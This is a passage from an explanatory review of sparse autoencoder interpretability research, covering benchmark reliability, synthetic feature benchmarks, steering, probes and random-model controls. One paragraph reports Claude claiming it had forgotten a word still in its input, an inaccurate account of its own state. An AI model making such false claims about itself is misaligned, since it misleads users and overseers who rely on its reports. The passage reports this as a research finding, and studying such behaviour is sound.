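| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 removed | 0.351 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
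| TPP, 50 removed | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 removed | 0.345 | 2.8% | 0.039 |

For TPP with 50 latents removed, a single comparison between two SAEs is reliable only if their scores differ by almost as much as the score itself. With 20 removed, the setting behind SAEBench's main results, the smallest reliable gap works out to about 0.06, which is larger than the SAE's score of 0.045.

Matryoshka's lead on SCR is too large to be noise of this kind. With 20 latents removed, the same SAE scored 0.263, and a gap of about 0.03 would be reliable. On a score of that size, Matryoshka's 30–40% lead would be a gap of 0.08 or more.

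RAVEL's score is the average of two components, cause and isolation, and it is more stable than either. Each component varied by about 0.02 between runs, roughly ten times as much as the average did. The trained mask apparently balances the two differently each time, so their variations largely cancel in the average.

The version of sparse probing with 113 datasets, sae-probes, was added to SAEBench after the original publication. It also sets the strength of the classifier's regularisation by cross-validation, so the result depends less on how the researcher trains the classifier. Chanin found it the most reliable of the scores tested, apart from plain reconstruction, and recommends using many more datasets in the rest of the suite, where SCR and TPP use two each.

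### Scores that fall as training continues

Chanin next trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored 28 snapshots of each. Reconstruction, both kinds of sparse probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL improved steadily during training. TPP improved when the benchmark removed 10 latents or fewer, but fell in all four SAEs when it removed 50 or more. SCR fell in both BatchTopK SAEs with 10 latents removed, by up to 0.065 per billion tokens, and in all four SAEs with 50 or more removed. Taken at face value, these declines mean the SAEs were getting worse.

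Chanin treats that conclusion as absurd and therefore as evidence against the scores, but it has a possible explanation. Longer training could deepen the gaps that absorption leaves in broad latents, and a flat dictionary's scores on a good test of separation between concepts should then fall. With 20 latents removed, SCR fell in both BatchTopK SAEs and rose slightly in the Matryoshka SAE with an L0 of 50, roughly as this explanation predicts. It doesn't explain why SCR also fell in Matryoshka SAEs when the benchmark removed more latents. Determining whether the conclusion is right or the scores are unreliable requires data in which the right answer is known.

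### Telling similar SAEs apart

Most SAE research compares small changes to a design, which are harder to tell apart than BatchTopK and Matryoshka. Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants that differed only in how many nested sizes each training step used, from one to four, with three random seeds per variant. The audit divided the variation in each score among the variant, the training seed and the fluctuation between snapshots.

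The variant explained more than 20% of the variation in only seven of the 34 scores. Noise alone would exceed that level less than once in a thousand trials. Four of the seven scores measure reconstruction or count live latents. The other three are sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and RAVEL, and the variant explained only about a quarter of their variation. Another twelve scores gave weak evidence of a difference between variants.

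For SCR with 10 latents removed, the best variant was different for each of the three seeds. Random rankings would produce this result 38% of the time, so it is weak evidence by itself, but it shows how a variant can come out best in a single training run by luck. Rankings from different scores also barely agreed on the four similar SAEs, where the average rank correlation between scores was 0.08, compared with 0.44 on the four very different ones.

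These findings weaken the evidence for some of the smaller differences reported between nested dictionaries. Bussmann and colleagues saw slightly lower SCR and probing scores with random nested sizes than with fixed ones, but the random seed could easily account for that difference. The study of balanced Matryoshka SAEs used ten seeds per setting, so its averages are more reliable, although one of the three measures that improved was of the same kind as TPP.

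### A benchmark with known features

SynthSAEBench, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, can settle such questions for artificial activations, whose true features are known. Its generator builds each activation in four steps:

1. Draw a random number for every feature, with some correlation between features, and mark the feature as present if the number passes a threshold. The thresholds make the most common feature appear on 40% of samples and the rarest on 0.05%.
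2. Give each feature that is present a random strength, usually around 4 or 5.
3. Apply the rules of the trees. A child disappears if its parent is absent, at most one of a parent's children can remain, and a child is stronger when its parent is.
4. Multiply each feature's direction by its strength and add up the results, along with a constant offset.

Of the 16,384 features, 10,880 form 128 trees, each with a root, four children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. The rest belong to no tree. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the features crowd one another about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

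Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained L1, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs with 4,096 latents each, at L0s from 15 to 45, with five seeds per setting. One run takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single H100 processor. For most designs, the differences between seeds were too small to see on a graph.

Matryoshka SAEs scored highest on both main measures, F1 and the match with the true directions, but reconstructed the activations poorly. Their best F1 was about 0.88. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations well but scored low on both main measures. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs performed similarly to each other on every measure, as they do on language models.

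The order stayed the same when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the strength of the correlations, the frequency of the features and the depth of the trees. The one exception was when features varied greatly in strength. L1 SAEs then matched the true directions best, and the researchers don't know why.

### Precision, recall and the gap to supervised probes

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

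$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a feature is present in 100 of 10,000 samples. A strict latent fires on 80 samples, 76 of them correctly, which gives a precision of 95%, a recall of 76% and an F1 of 0.84. A lenient latent fires on 150 samples, 95 of them correctly, which raises recall to 95% but lowers precision to 63% and F1 to 0.76.

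Recall rose with L0 and precision fell, both in SynthSAEBench and on first letters in Gemma. This is probably because a higher L0 lets weaker activations through, and some of them are faint but real occurrences of a feature while others are interference from features with similar directions. Changing L0 can trade missed occurrences for false activations, or the reverse, across the whole dictionary, but reducing both takes an encoder that separates similar features more cleanly.

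The activations do contain enough information for that. The researchers trained a linear classifier on labelled samples for each of the 4,096 most common features, and these classifiers reached a mean F1 of 0.974 (precision 0.980, recall 0.968). An SAE's encoder is also linear, so its simple form doesn't explain the gap. But the classifiers had the advantage of labels and of separate thresholds, each tuned to maximise F1, whereas all the latents of a BatchTopK SAE share one threshold. The changes that Claude later found raised the F1 of SAEs to 0.97 without labels, so at least on this benchmark the gap came from how the SAEs were trained.

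### What synthetic data can't settle

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a lower bound. Every feature is a linear direction by construction, so a design that fails there is unlikely to work on a language model, but one that succeeds may still fail on features that lie on circles or have some structure nobody has thought to simulate. The benchmark's settings, such as the number of features and the strength of their correlations, are informed guesses.

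The benchmark also suits Matryoshka SAEs unusually well. Two thirds of the features belong to strict trees, which nesting is meant to handle. The generator assigns the highest frequencies to the 128 roots, so the most common features are also the broadest. The Matryoshka SAEs in the study had 128 latents in their first group, one for each root, and researchers could not arrange such a match on a language model. Matryoshka SAEs kept their lead on data with trees of up to six levels, but those data also had 128 roots.

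Nesting gave no clear advantage in the chess model, a real network whose features may form few hierarchies. Together with the synthetic result, this suggests that the benefit of nesting depends on how much of a model's knowledge is hierarchical, which is unknown for language models.

### Testing the tests

SynthSAEBench also lets researchers check the SAEBench scores. Chanin built artificial versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP and applied them to 35 SAEs trained on the synthetic data. A trustworthy score should rank those SAEs roughly in order of their true quality. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and how well the SAEs' directions match the true features, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The settings are the number of latents probed or removed.

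| Score | Small setting | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4, 16) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

Sparse probing did reasonably well, though it is easy to max out. With 16 latents, nearly all trained SAEs scored above 0.99, although their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

TPP scores with 10 latents removed had no relation to how well the directions matched. The relation became positive when more latents were removed, but at those settings the score fell during training on Gemma. TPP also tracked quality better when the test concerned features the SAE was too small to have latents for, which suggests that the score responds to some kind of mixing.

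SCR gave acceptable results when the benchmark removed few latents and perverse results when it removed many. Even with 10 removed, it failed one check badly, scoring 11 of the 35 trained SAEs above Chanin's ideal SAE, whose latents were exactly the 4,096 most common features. One possible reason is that the benchmark removes a fixed number of latents. In a perfect dictionary, a single latent represents the misleading cue, so the other nine removals can only destroy information that the classifier needs. In a mixed dictionary, the cue is spread over many latents, so more of the removals help. Chanin doesn't test this explanation.

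This result makes it hard to argue that falling SCR scores reflect real damage, because here SCR also ranks mixed dictionaries above a perfect one. SCR still has some value, since its correlation with quality stayed positive with up to 20 latents removed, the setting SAEBench uses for its main results. When Chanin changed the synthetic data, the correlation ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, but each of those figures comes from only five trained SAEs.

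As a last check, Chanin deliberately broke copies of a Gemma Scope SAE. One copy had a shuffled decoder, so each latent fired at the right time but added another latent's direction. Another had random weights in place of the trained ones, with a threshold that kept L0 the same.

| Score | Intact SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, original version | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
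| Sparse probing, 113 datasets | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 removed | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 removed | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Probing and automated interpretability depend only on when latents fire, so an SAE would keep its scores on both even if every decoder direction were wrong. The most reliable score in the suite therefore can't detect errors in the decoder, including those that hedging causes. Random weights also get a higher interpretability score than one might expect, 0.694, which is close to the 0.71 that a judge would get by always answering "no". Only RAVEL has low noise and is also sensitive to the decoder.

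### Do easily described latents steer better?

Many researchers want to use latents as well as describe them. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (ICLR 2026), Wang, Hu and colleagues tested whether SAEs with more interpretable latents are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs, each with about 16,000 latents, on Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B, using five designs and six levels of L0 from about 50 to 820. They measured interpretability with the SAEBench score and steering with AxBench, a public benchmark.

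They steered each model with 100 latents per SAE while it answered ordinary instructions. They tried six strengths, chose the best one on five instructions and tested it on five others. A language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept ($C$), followed the instruction ($I$) and read fluently ($F$). The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three:

$$\text{steering score} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

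A zero on any of them makes the overall score zero, so an answer that repeats "cake" forty times scores zero. Average scores for the three models were low, between 0.13 and 0.17 out of 2.

Across the 90 SAEs, interpretability and steering had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. This means that in about 65% of pairs of SAEs, the one with more interpretable latents also steered better, compared with 50% expected by chance. The correlation was strongest in the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54 for an L0 of about 50, and indistinguishable from zero in the densest.

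Wang and colleagues then kept only latents likely to steer well. To find these, they amplified each latent and measured how much the model's confidence in its most likely next token changed, in either direction. Selecting latents with large changes raised average steering scores to between 0.29 and 0.40, and the correlation with interpretability dropped to about 0.08, which may not differ from zero. Part of that drop may be an artefact, because the researchers tried several subsets of latents for each SAE and kept the best-scoring one, so the new steering scores partly reflect luck.

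The shuffled decoder explains why a strong relation between interpretability and steering was unlikely. Automated interpretability depends on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines, while steering uses only the decoder direction, so a latent can do well on one and badly on the other. The correlation was also measured across whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether the more interpretable latents within one SAE steer better than the less interpretable ones. Wang and colleagues included no Matryoshka SAEs, which leaves open whether nested dictionaries are better for steering.

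### Which rankings survive

Without SCR and TPP, Matryoshka SAEs keep three of their five leads in SAEBench. The sparse probing lead is the weakest, because SAEs of all designs scored within a narrow range and a single comparison needs a gap of about 0.035 to rule out noise. The absorption lead, at 0.05 against 0.49 for BatchTopK, is far too large to be noise, but the score is based on spelling. The audit also left it out because it diagnoses one fault instead of measuring general quality. RAVEL passed the reliability checks and depends on the decoder, so it is probably the best evidence from a language model. However, it covers only cities and Nobel laureates, and it gives higher scores at L0s where the Matryoshka lead tends to disappear.

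Together with the synthetic results, this evidence justifies preferring Matryoshka over flat SAEs for finding broad concepts at L0s of about 40 to 200. But it doesn't show that they are better in general, because BatchTopK SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately at those L0s, and nesting showed no advantage on SCR in Pythia-160M or in the chess model.

L1 SAEs also reconstruct worse than the newer designs on both benchmarks, though they are surprisingly strong in single-latent probing and in reproducibility between seeds. BatchTopK and JumpReLU score closely enough on both benchmarks that a researcher can choose between them for convenience. For example, BatchTopK lets the researcher set L0 directly.

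Rankings among variants of the Matryoshka design are much less reliable. Changing the number of groups, their sizes or the weight on each shifts the scores by amounts that a different training seed could also produce. Showing that one setting is best therefore requires several seeds per setting and a score that is sensitive to the difference, such as RAVEL or sae-probes.

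## What do these dictionaries show about the features a model uses, and what do they miss?

A researcher who finds a latent that fires on the Golden Gate Bridge usually wants to conclude something about the language model, not just about the dictionary. That conclusion can involve three separate claims, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The latent matches the concept | The latent fires when the concept is present and not otherwise |
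| The model represents the concept | The match is much weaker in a control, such as a model with random weights |
| The model uses the concept | Removing the latent's contribution changes the output as the concept predicts |

A latent can match a concept that is obvious from the text even if the model has learned nothing about that concept, and a model can represent something that its later layers ignore. It is also easy to overestimate how well a latent matches a concept, because its strongest examples can't show where it fails to activate, as the latent for words starting with S does on "short".

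### Three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known attempt to support all three claims in a large model is Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three SAEs with an L1 penalty on activations from halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, which was Anthropic's medium-sized production model at the time. Each SAE had an L0 below 300 and explained at least 65% of the variance.

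| Latents | Dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

The largest dictionary was 32 times as wide as the smallest but had only about 11 times as many live latents.

The reissued paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), reports that latents with similar decoder directions tended to have related meanings, and that larger dictionaries were more detailed. Latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio, also in San Francisco, were close to the Golden Gate Bridge latent. Those for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were farther away, and those for tourist attractions in other countries, such as the Isle of Skye, were farther still. A single "San Francisco" latent in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake latents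 nearby with no counterpart in the smallest, so the extra width added new content as well as splitting old latents.

Many narrow concepts were still missing from the largest dictionary. Claude could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. They looked only at the five strongest latents on the last token of each prompt, so they may have missed some weaker ones.

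Whether a concept had its own latent depended largely on how often it appeared in text. The researchers checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. In each dictionary, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent if its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, or roughly one occurrence per 12 million tokens for the largest dictionary. If the pattern continues, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents. The SAEs' training text resembled Claude's, so the result doesn't show whether the limit comes from the SAE's training data or from what the model learned.

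A concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. The dictionary's width therefore affects how narrow its latents are more directly than which concepts it can express.

### What steering and removal showed in Claude

Latents can be abstract. One in the smallest dictionary fires on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, and on other programming errors such as division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. The researchers concluded that it represents many kinds of coding errors, though not necessarily all of them.

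Researchers tested the effect of a code-error latent by fixing its activation at chosen values while the model ran. At three times the latent's highest observed value, the model produced an error message for correct code. At minus five times that value, it predicted the output that faulty code would have given without the bug. When they set a Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

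These experiments show that the directions can change behaviour in ways that fit their labels. But the experiments use values the model never produces on its own, and the researchers selected the examples. Typical latents steer much less well. In the study of 90 SAEs on smaller models, average steering scores were below 0.2 out of 2.

The effect of removing a latent that is active at its natural strength is better evidence that the model uses it. The researchers had Claude complete a sentence about the capital of the state where the basketball player Kobe Bryant played. The answer is Sacramento, because Bryant played for the Los Angeles Lakers in California. They set each active latent to zero in turn and measured how much Claude's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" fell. The five latents with the largest effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers.

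Most of these latents were not among the most active on the prompt. The Lakers latent ranked 70th by activation, and the California latent 97th. When the researchers asked instead for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the Bryant and Lakers latents still mattered, but removing California or Los Angeles had little effect. This suggests that Claude used the location only when the question required it. The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and on some other prompts they found only latents tied to the input or the output, with no intermediate steps.

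### Training on the model's output

An SAE trained on reconstruction has no information about which parts of an activation the model uses. *End-to-end* SAEs address this by training on the model's predictions. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, by Braun, Taylor and colleagues, replaces the activation with the SAE's output, runs the rest of the language model, and compares the resulting next-token probabilities $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ with the original ones $\mathbf{y}$:

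$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \text{KL}(\hat{\mathbf{y}}, \mathbf{y}) + \lambda\,\|\mathbf{a}\|_1$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more. The language model's weights stay fixed.

Such an SAE could preserve the output by sending information through later layers in a way the original model doesn't. A second version therefore also penalizes squared differences from the original activations in all later layers. Braun and colleagues compared both versions with an ordinary L1 SAE on GPT-2 Small, using 46,080 latents each. The table shows three SAEs from layer 6 that worsened next-token prediction by similar amounts:

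| Training | L0 | Live latents | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 69.4 | 26,000 | about 0.145 |
| Output only | 27.5 | 22,000 | about 0.145 |
| Output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | about 0.125 |

The ordinary SAE needed about twice as many active latents or more to preserve the model's predictions. Making it wider or training it on more data didn't noticeably close the gap. Much of what a reconstruction SAE learns therefore seems to matter little for predicting the next token, even if it is present in the activations.

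Some of the extra latents probably represented fine distinctions of this kind. Cosine similarity between nearest-neighbour decoder directions was 0.04 higher in the ordinary SAE than in the version that also matches later layers, and 0.17 higher than in the output-only version. Braun and colleagues take this as a sign that the ordinary SAE splits features more.

However, an SAE can match the model's output without identifying the model's own features. The output-only SAE produced later-layer activations that were far from the originals, and two random seeds gave quite different dictionaries. The version that also matched later layers avoided both problems, and its latents were at least as easy to describe as those of the ordinary SAE. But the end-to-end methods took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train as the ordinary SAE.

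End-to-end training also keeps the incentive for absorption. In the earlier example with a parent and a child feature, the absorbed dictionary reconstructs every activation exactly, so it leaves the model's output unchanged while using fewer active latents than the faithful dictionary.

### Reading a latent's role from the weights

A latent's effect also depends on which parts of the model read its decoder direction. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) estimates this from the weights, without collecting text that activates the latent. The paper applies the method to SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B.

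For each latent, they compute two lists of token scores:

$$\mathbf{s}_{\text{in}} = W_E\,\mathbf{e}_j \qquad\qquad \mathbf{s}_{\text{out}} = W_U^\top\,\text{norm}(\mathbf{d}_j)$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_j$ is the latent's encoder direction and $\mathbf{d}_j$ its decoder direction. The matrix $W_E$ holds the vectors that represent input tokens, and $W_U$ turns the model's final activation into scores for the next token. The first list estimates which input tokens activate the latent, and the second estimates which output tokens the latent makes more likely. For example, one latent in Gemma-2-9B promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and similar words.

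Liu and Deng call a latent "semantic" if its ten highest-scoring tokens are similar in both spelling and meaning, and its scores concentrate on a few tokens. On average, about a quarter of Gemma latents met these criteria when judged by the output list. That share depends on the cut-offs they chose, but the pattern across layers persisted when they varied the cut-offs. Gemma had more semantic latents near the beginning and end than in the middle. In Llama, latents tied to input tokens were common in early layers, and latents tied to output tokens became common later.

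They then removed individual latents on the text where each fires most strongly. In 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model, removing a semantic latent changed the score of its top token more than removing a comparable non-semantic latent did. The median changes were 0.8 to 7.1 for semantic latents and 0.02 to 0.13 for the others.

Some latents instead affect attention, which moves information between tokens. Each position's query helps determine which earlier positions it attends to, and its key helps determine how strongly later positions attend to it. Liu and Deng multiplied decoder directions by the next layer's query and key weights to find latents likely to affect attention. Removing latents that specialise in queries typically changed the relevant attention at least 43 times as much as removing matched latents, and removing those that specialise in keys typically changed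 it at least 9 times as much.

A description such as "fires on dates" would miss these effects because it covers only when a latent fires. The weights also give a partial account, since they cover direct links to tokens and to the next attention layer but not the many indirect routes through later layers. A middle-layer latent for errors in code could therefore fail the token test and still represent a clear concept. The removal tests used the text on which each latent fires most strongly, so they don't measure how much the latent matters on ordinary text.

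### Probes do better on known concepts

If latents separate the model's concepts cleanly, they should help with tasks that depend on those concepts. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tests this with 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a headline appeared on a front page. Most results use layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and the Gemma Scope SAEs.

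They compared classifiers trained on 16 or 128 latents, chosen much as in SAEBench, with five kinds of classifier trained on the raw activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks.

Comparing many SAEs and reporting the best one on the test data would have favoured SAEs by chance. The researchers therefore picked the best method for each task on separate validation data, and tested whether adding SAE classifiers to the options improved the results. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

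With up to 1,024 training examples, SAE classifiers scored best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including them as an option slightly lowered the average test score. The researchers then tried conditions in which clean concepts should help most. They reduced the training set to as few as two examples, made one class rare, mislabelled up to half of the examples, or tested on a different kind of text. SAE classifiers gave no average improvement in any of these conditions.

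A result that at first seemed more favourable to SAEs depended on a weak comparison. SAE classifiers restricted to the last token won on only 2.2% of tasks. When they could use each latent's strongest activation anywhere in the text, they won on 19.6% against ordinary last-token classifiers. This fell to 8.7% once the ordinary classifiers could also combine information from all tokens.

Dictionary settings made little difference. SAE classifiers did better with a higher L0, while width mattered relatively little. In a separate comparison on Gemma-2-2B of eight SAE designs, including BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, newer designs scored slightly higher on average, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

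A label can make a latent look broader than it is. One latent in a Gemma SAE was automatically labeled "mentions of living rooms", and it detected the phrase almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations of the same texts, the AUC fell to 0.64. The latent didn't fire on the French phrase, and it was weaker in every other language tested than in English. By contrast, Claude's Golden Gate Bridge latent was the strongest latent on sentences about the bridge in several languages. The Gemma result alone isn't enough to tell whether the model lacks a shared concept of a living room or the SAE failed to find it.

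A latent can be faithful to the model and still lose to a supervised classifier, because the classifier learns from labels for that exact task. Kantamneni and colleagues add that even the model's true features might help only slightly. But for these SAEs and tasks, the result rules out a practical advantage that many had expected. An ordinary probe is probably the better starting point for anyone who already has labelled examples of a concept.

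### The part that SAEs leave unexplained

Some of the information that probes can use may be missing from the latents. The Claude SAEs left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. The unexplained part can affect the model's behaviour. Braun and colleagues cite earlier work in which a significant share of some causal effects passed through the SAE's error instead of its latents.

If the error consists of features too rare to have their own latents, a wider dictionary should eventually capture them. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), by Engels, Riggs and Tegmark, gives a reason to doubt that this covers everything. They use linear regression to predict the error $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$ from the original activation, which splits it into two parts:

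$$\mathbf{e} = M\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{n}$$

The matrix $M$ gives the best linear prediction, and $\mathbf{n}$ is what remains. Missing linear features should contribute mainly to the predictable part, because a linear measurement of the activation can estimate how strongly each is present.

The researchers then trained new SAEs on each part of the error separately, including the error from a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of about 60. SAEs trained on the unpredictable part reconstructed it less well, and their latents were less interpretable. The size of the unpredictable part was also harder to predict from the activation, which the researchers take as a sign that it contains fewer features that lack a latent. Making the SAE wider may therefore do little to reduce this part of the error.

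Variance explained can also miss errors that affect predictions. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained JumpReLU SAEs on Qwen3 models. Raising the target L0 from 80 to 160 barely changed variance explained, but the language model generally predicted text better from the reconstruction.

A single-layer SAE can also miss features that a model spreads over several layers, which Templeton and colleagues suspect happens often. Their SAEs took the sum of all earlier layers' outputs as input, which should help with features already complete by that point. Features that later layers help to build would still be hard to interpret.

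### Concepts that form a circle or curve

SAEs can also reconstruct a concept well without making its structure explicit. Some language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle. An SAE can give each day its own latent and reconstruct all seven exactly. Each latent then has a sensible label, but none contains the order of the days, which a model would need to work out what day comes two days after Friday. A researcher has to recover that order by comparing the latents' directions.

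The problem is worse when a concept can take any value along the circle, as the time of day might. Suppose its points lie on a circle of radius 1, and the SAE has $n$ evenly spaced latents but can fire only one for this concept. The latent nearest to a point is off by at most an angle of $\pi/n$, and the average squared error is

$$\bar{E}(n) = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{n}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{n}$$

The error is about 0.050 with 8 latents, 0.013 with 16 and 0.003 with 32. Each doubling cuts it to roughly a quarter, so a wider dictionary keeps reducing the error by dividing the circle into shorter arcs. This looks like feature splitting, even though the narrower latents don't correspond to narrower concepts in the model.

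If the SAE could activate two neighbouring latents at once, it could reconstruct every point between them exactly. A low L0 therefore increases the training pressure to divide the circle. Allowing more active latents would remove this error, but researchers would still see several directions where the model has one circular variable. The 2024 Claude paper called features with more than one dimension "quite plausible".

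### Random dictionaries

Many scores that seem to support SAEs remain high when large parts of the SAE are random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 73,728 latents. They trained three kinds of restricted SAE:

- **Frozen decoder:** every decoder direction keeps its random starting value, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
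- **Frozen encoder:** every encoder direction stays random, so training can adjust only the threshold at which a latent fires and what it adds.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction.

The paper's main comparison shows only small differences:

| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Restricted SAE |
|---|---|---|
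| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact at a time (RAVEL) | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The soft-frozen SAE did best of the three, but it is only partly random because each latent can turn by up to 37 degrees from its starting direction. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, the closest of 73,728 random directions would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.09 to a given feature. Turning that direction 37 degrees toward the feature would raise the similarity to about 0.67, so the latent could still be a rough but useful match.

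The fully frozen versions did worse on several tests. Freezing the decoder lowered variance explained from 0.85 to 0.58 in one comparison, and RAVEL scores from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. Probing scores hardly changed, and in one case a frozen-decoder SAE matched the fully trained one at 0.70. With tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any labelled concept. Reconstruction and RAVEL scores, by contrast, distinguish learned directions from completely random ones.

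Korznikov and colleagues also tested feature recovery on synthetic data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, where 20 features were active at a time on average. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20 to match the data. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered only 3 at a similarity threshold of 0.8, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none, though all three explained about 67% of the variance.

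When feature frequencies varied widely, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, mainly the most common ones. TopK's success is surprising because BatchTopK did about as well or better in most earlier comparisons. Korznikov and colleagues think fixing the number of active latents on every input leaves less room for alternative solutions.

This test crowds the features together much more than most others. Garg and colleagues' rule is that linear readout needs a number of dimensions proportional to $k^2 \log m$, which is about 3,200 for these values if the constant is 1, but the data have only 100. The test shows that a matching width and L0 don't guarantee recovery, but its low percentages probably don't carry over to language models. Its features are also independent, so it contains no hierarchies for a Matryoshka SAE to preserve.

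### Random language models

A different control trains the SAE as usual, but on a language model whose learned weights have been replaced with random ones. Such a model has learned nothing about language, so any concept in the SAE's latents must come from the text or from the network's basic structure. Heap, Lawson and colleagues report in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) that automated interpretability scores do not distinguish these random models from trained ones.

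One likely reason is that even a random network gives different tokens different activations. An SAE could then learn a latent for commas even if the model had no concept of punctuation. The description "fires on commas" would accurately predict when the latent fires, but it would not show what the model had learned in training.

Claude's more abstract latents are harder to explain in this way. The inputs that activate the latent for errors in code share few tokens, and the Golden Gate Bridge latent fires on images as well as text, even though its SAE was trained only on text. A random model seems unlikely to represent such different inputs with a common direction. Researchers would still need to confirm this for a particular latent by training an SAE on a random version of the same model and searching it for a comparable latent.

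These controls mainly weaken the inference that a model represents a concept because a latent has a clear description. They matter less for experiments where removing a latent changes the model's answer in a specific, predicted way, as with Kobe Bryant and the Lakers.

### Finding concepts nobody thought to look for

Supporters of SAEs respond to the probing results by arguing that the method's main strength is discovering new concepts rather than detecting known ones. A probe needs labelled examples, so someone must first think of the concept. An SAE learns its dictionary without labels, and researchers can then search it for concepts they hadn't thought of.

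*Scaling Monosemanticity* gives an example of a concept that the researchers say they might not have thought to look for in advance. They asked Claude to forget a word, and it claimed it had, which is impossible because the word was still in its input. Among the active latents, they noticed one for internal conflict and dilemmas. When they raised it to twice its maximum, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget.

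They also compared latents with probes built from the same handful of examples. Each probe was the average activation on examples with a concept minus the average on examples without it. They couldn't interpret any of the probe directions from the text that activated them, and most didn't steer the model as intended. This comparison covered only a few concepts and a simple type of probe, so it doesn't conflict with the broader results of Kantamneni and colleagues.

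In Kantamneni's study, SAE latents also led the researchers to problems in two datasets. One latent fired on sentences that a standard grammar dataset had labelled as correct but that looked ungrammatical. Three large language models then judged 1,000 examples, and their majority vote differed from 25% of the labels. Through another latent, which fires mainly on punctuation, the researchers noticed that AI-written texts in a second dataset ended in a full stop more often than human ones. They later found both problems with ordinary logistic regression, so the SAE wasn't necessary for finding them.

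Large dictionaries are also hard to search. Marcílio-Jr and Eler argue that the main difficulty has shifted from learning latents to finding the interesting ones. Their tool, Concept Explorer, arranges written descriptions of latents on a map with several levels of detail, so a user can start with broad groups and zoom in on rare concepts. Because the tool places latents by their descriptions, an inaccurate description would put a latent in the wrong group.

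Finding a latent tells researchers more than failing to find one, which matters for safety. A surprising latent can suggest a hypothesis to test by other means. But the lack of a latent for deception would be weak evidence that a model doesn't represent it, given that the largest Claude dictionary lacked latents for about 40% of London's boroughs. *Scaling Monosemanticity* also cites a 2024 report by Robert Aizi that SAEs found only 9 of the 180 board features that researchers had good reason to expect in a model trained on the game Othello.

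### How AI companies use SAEs

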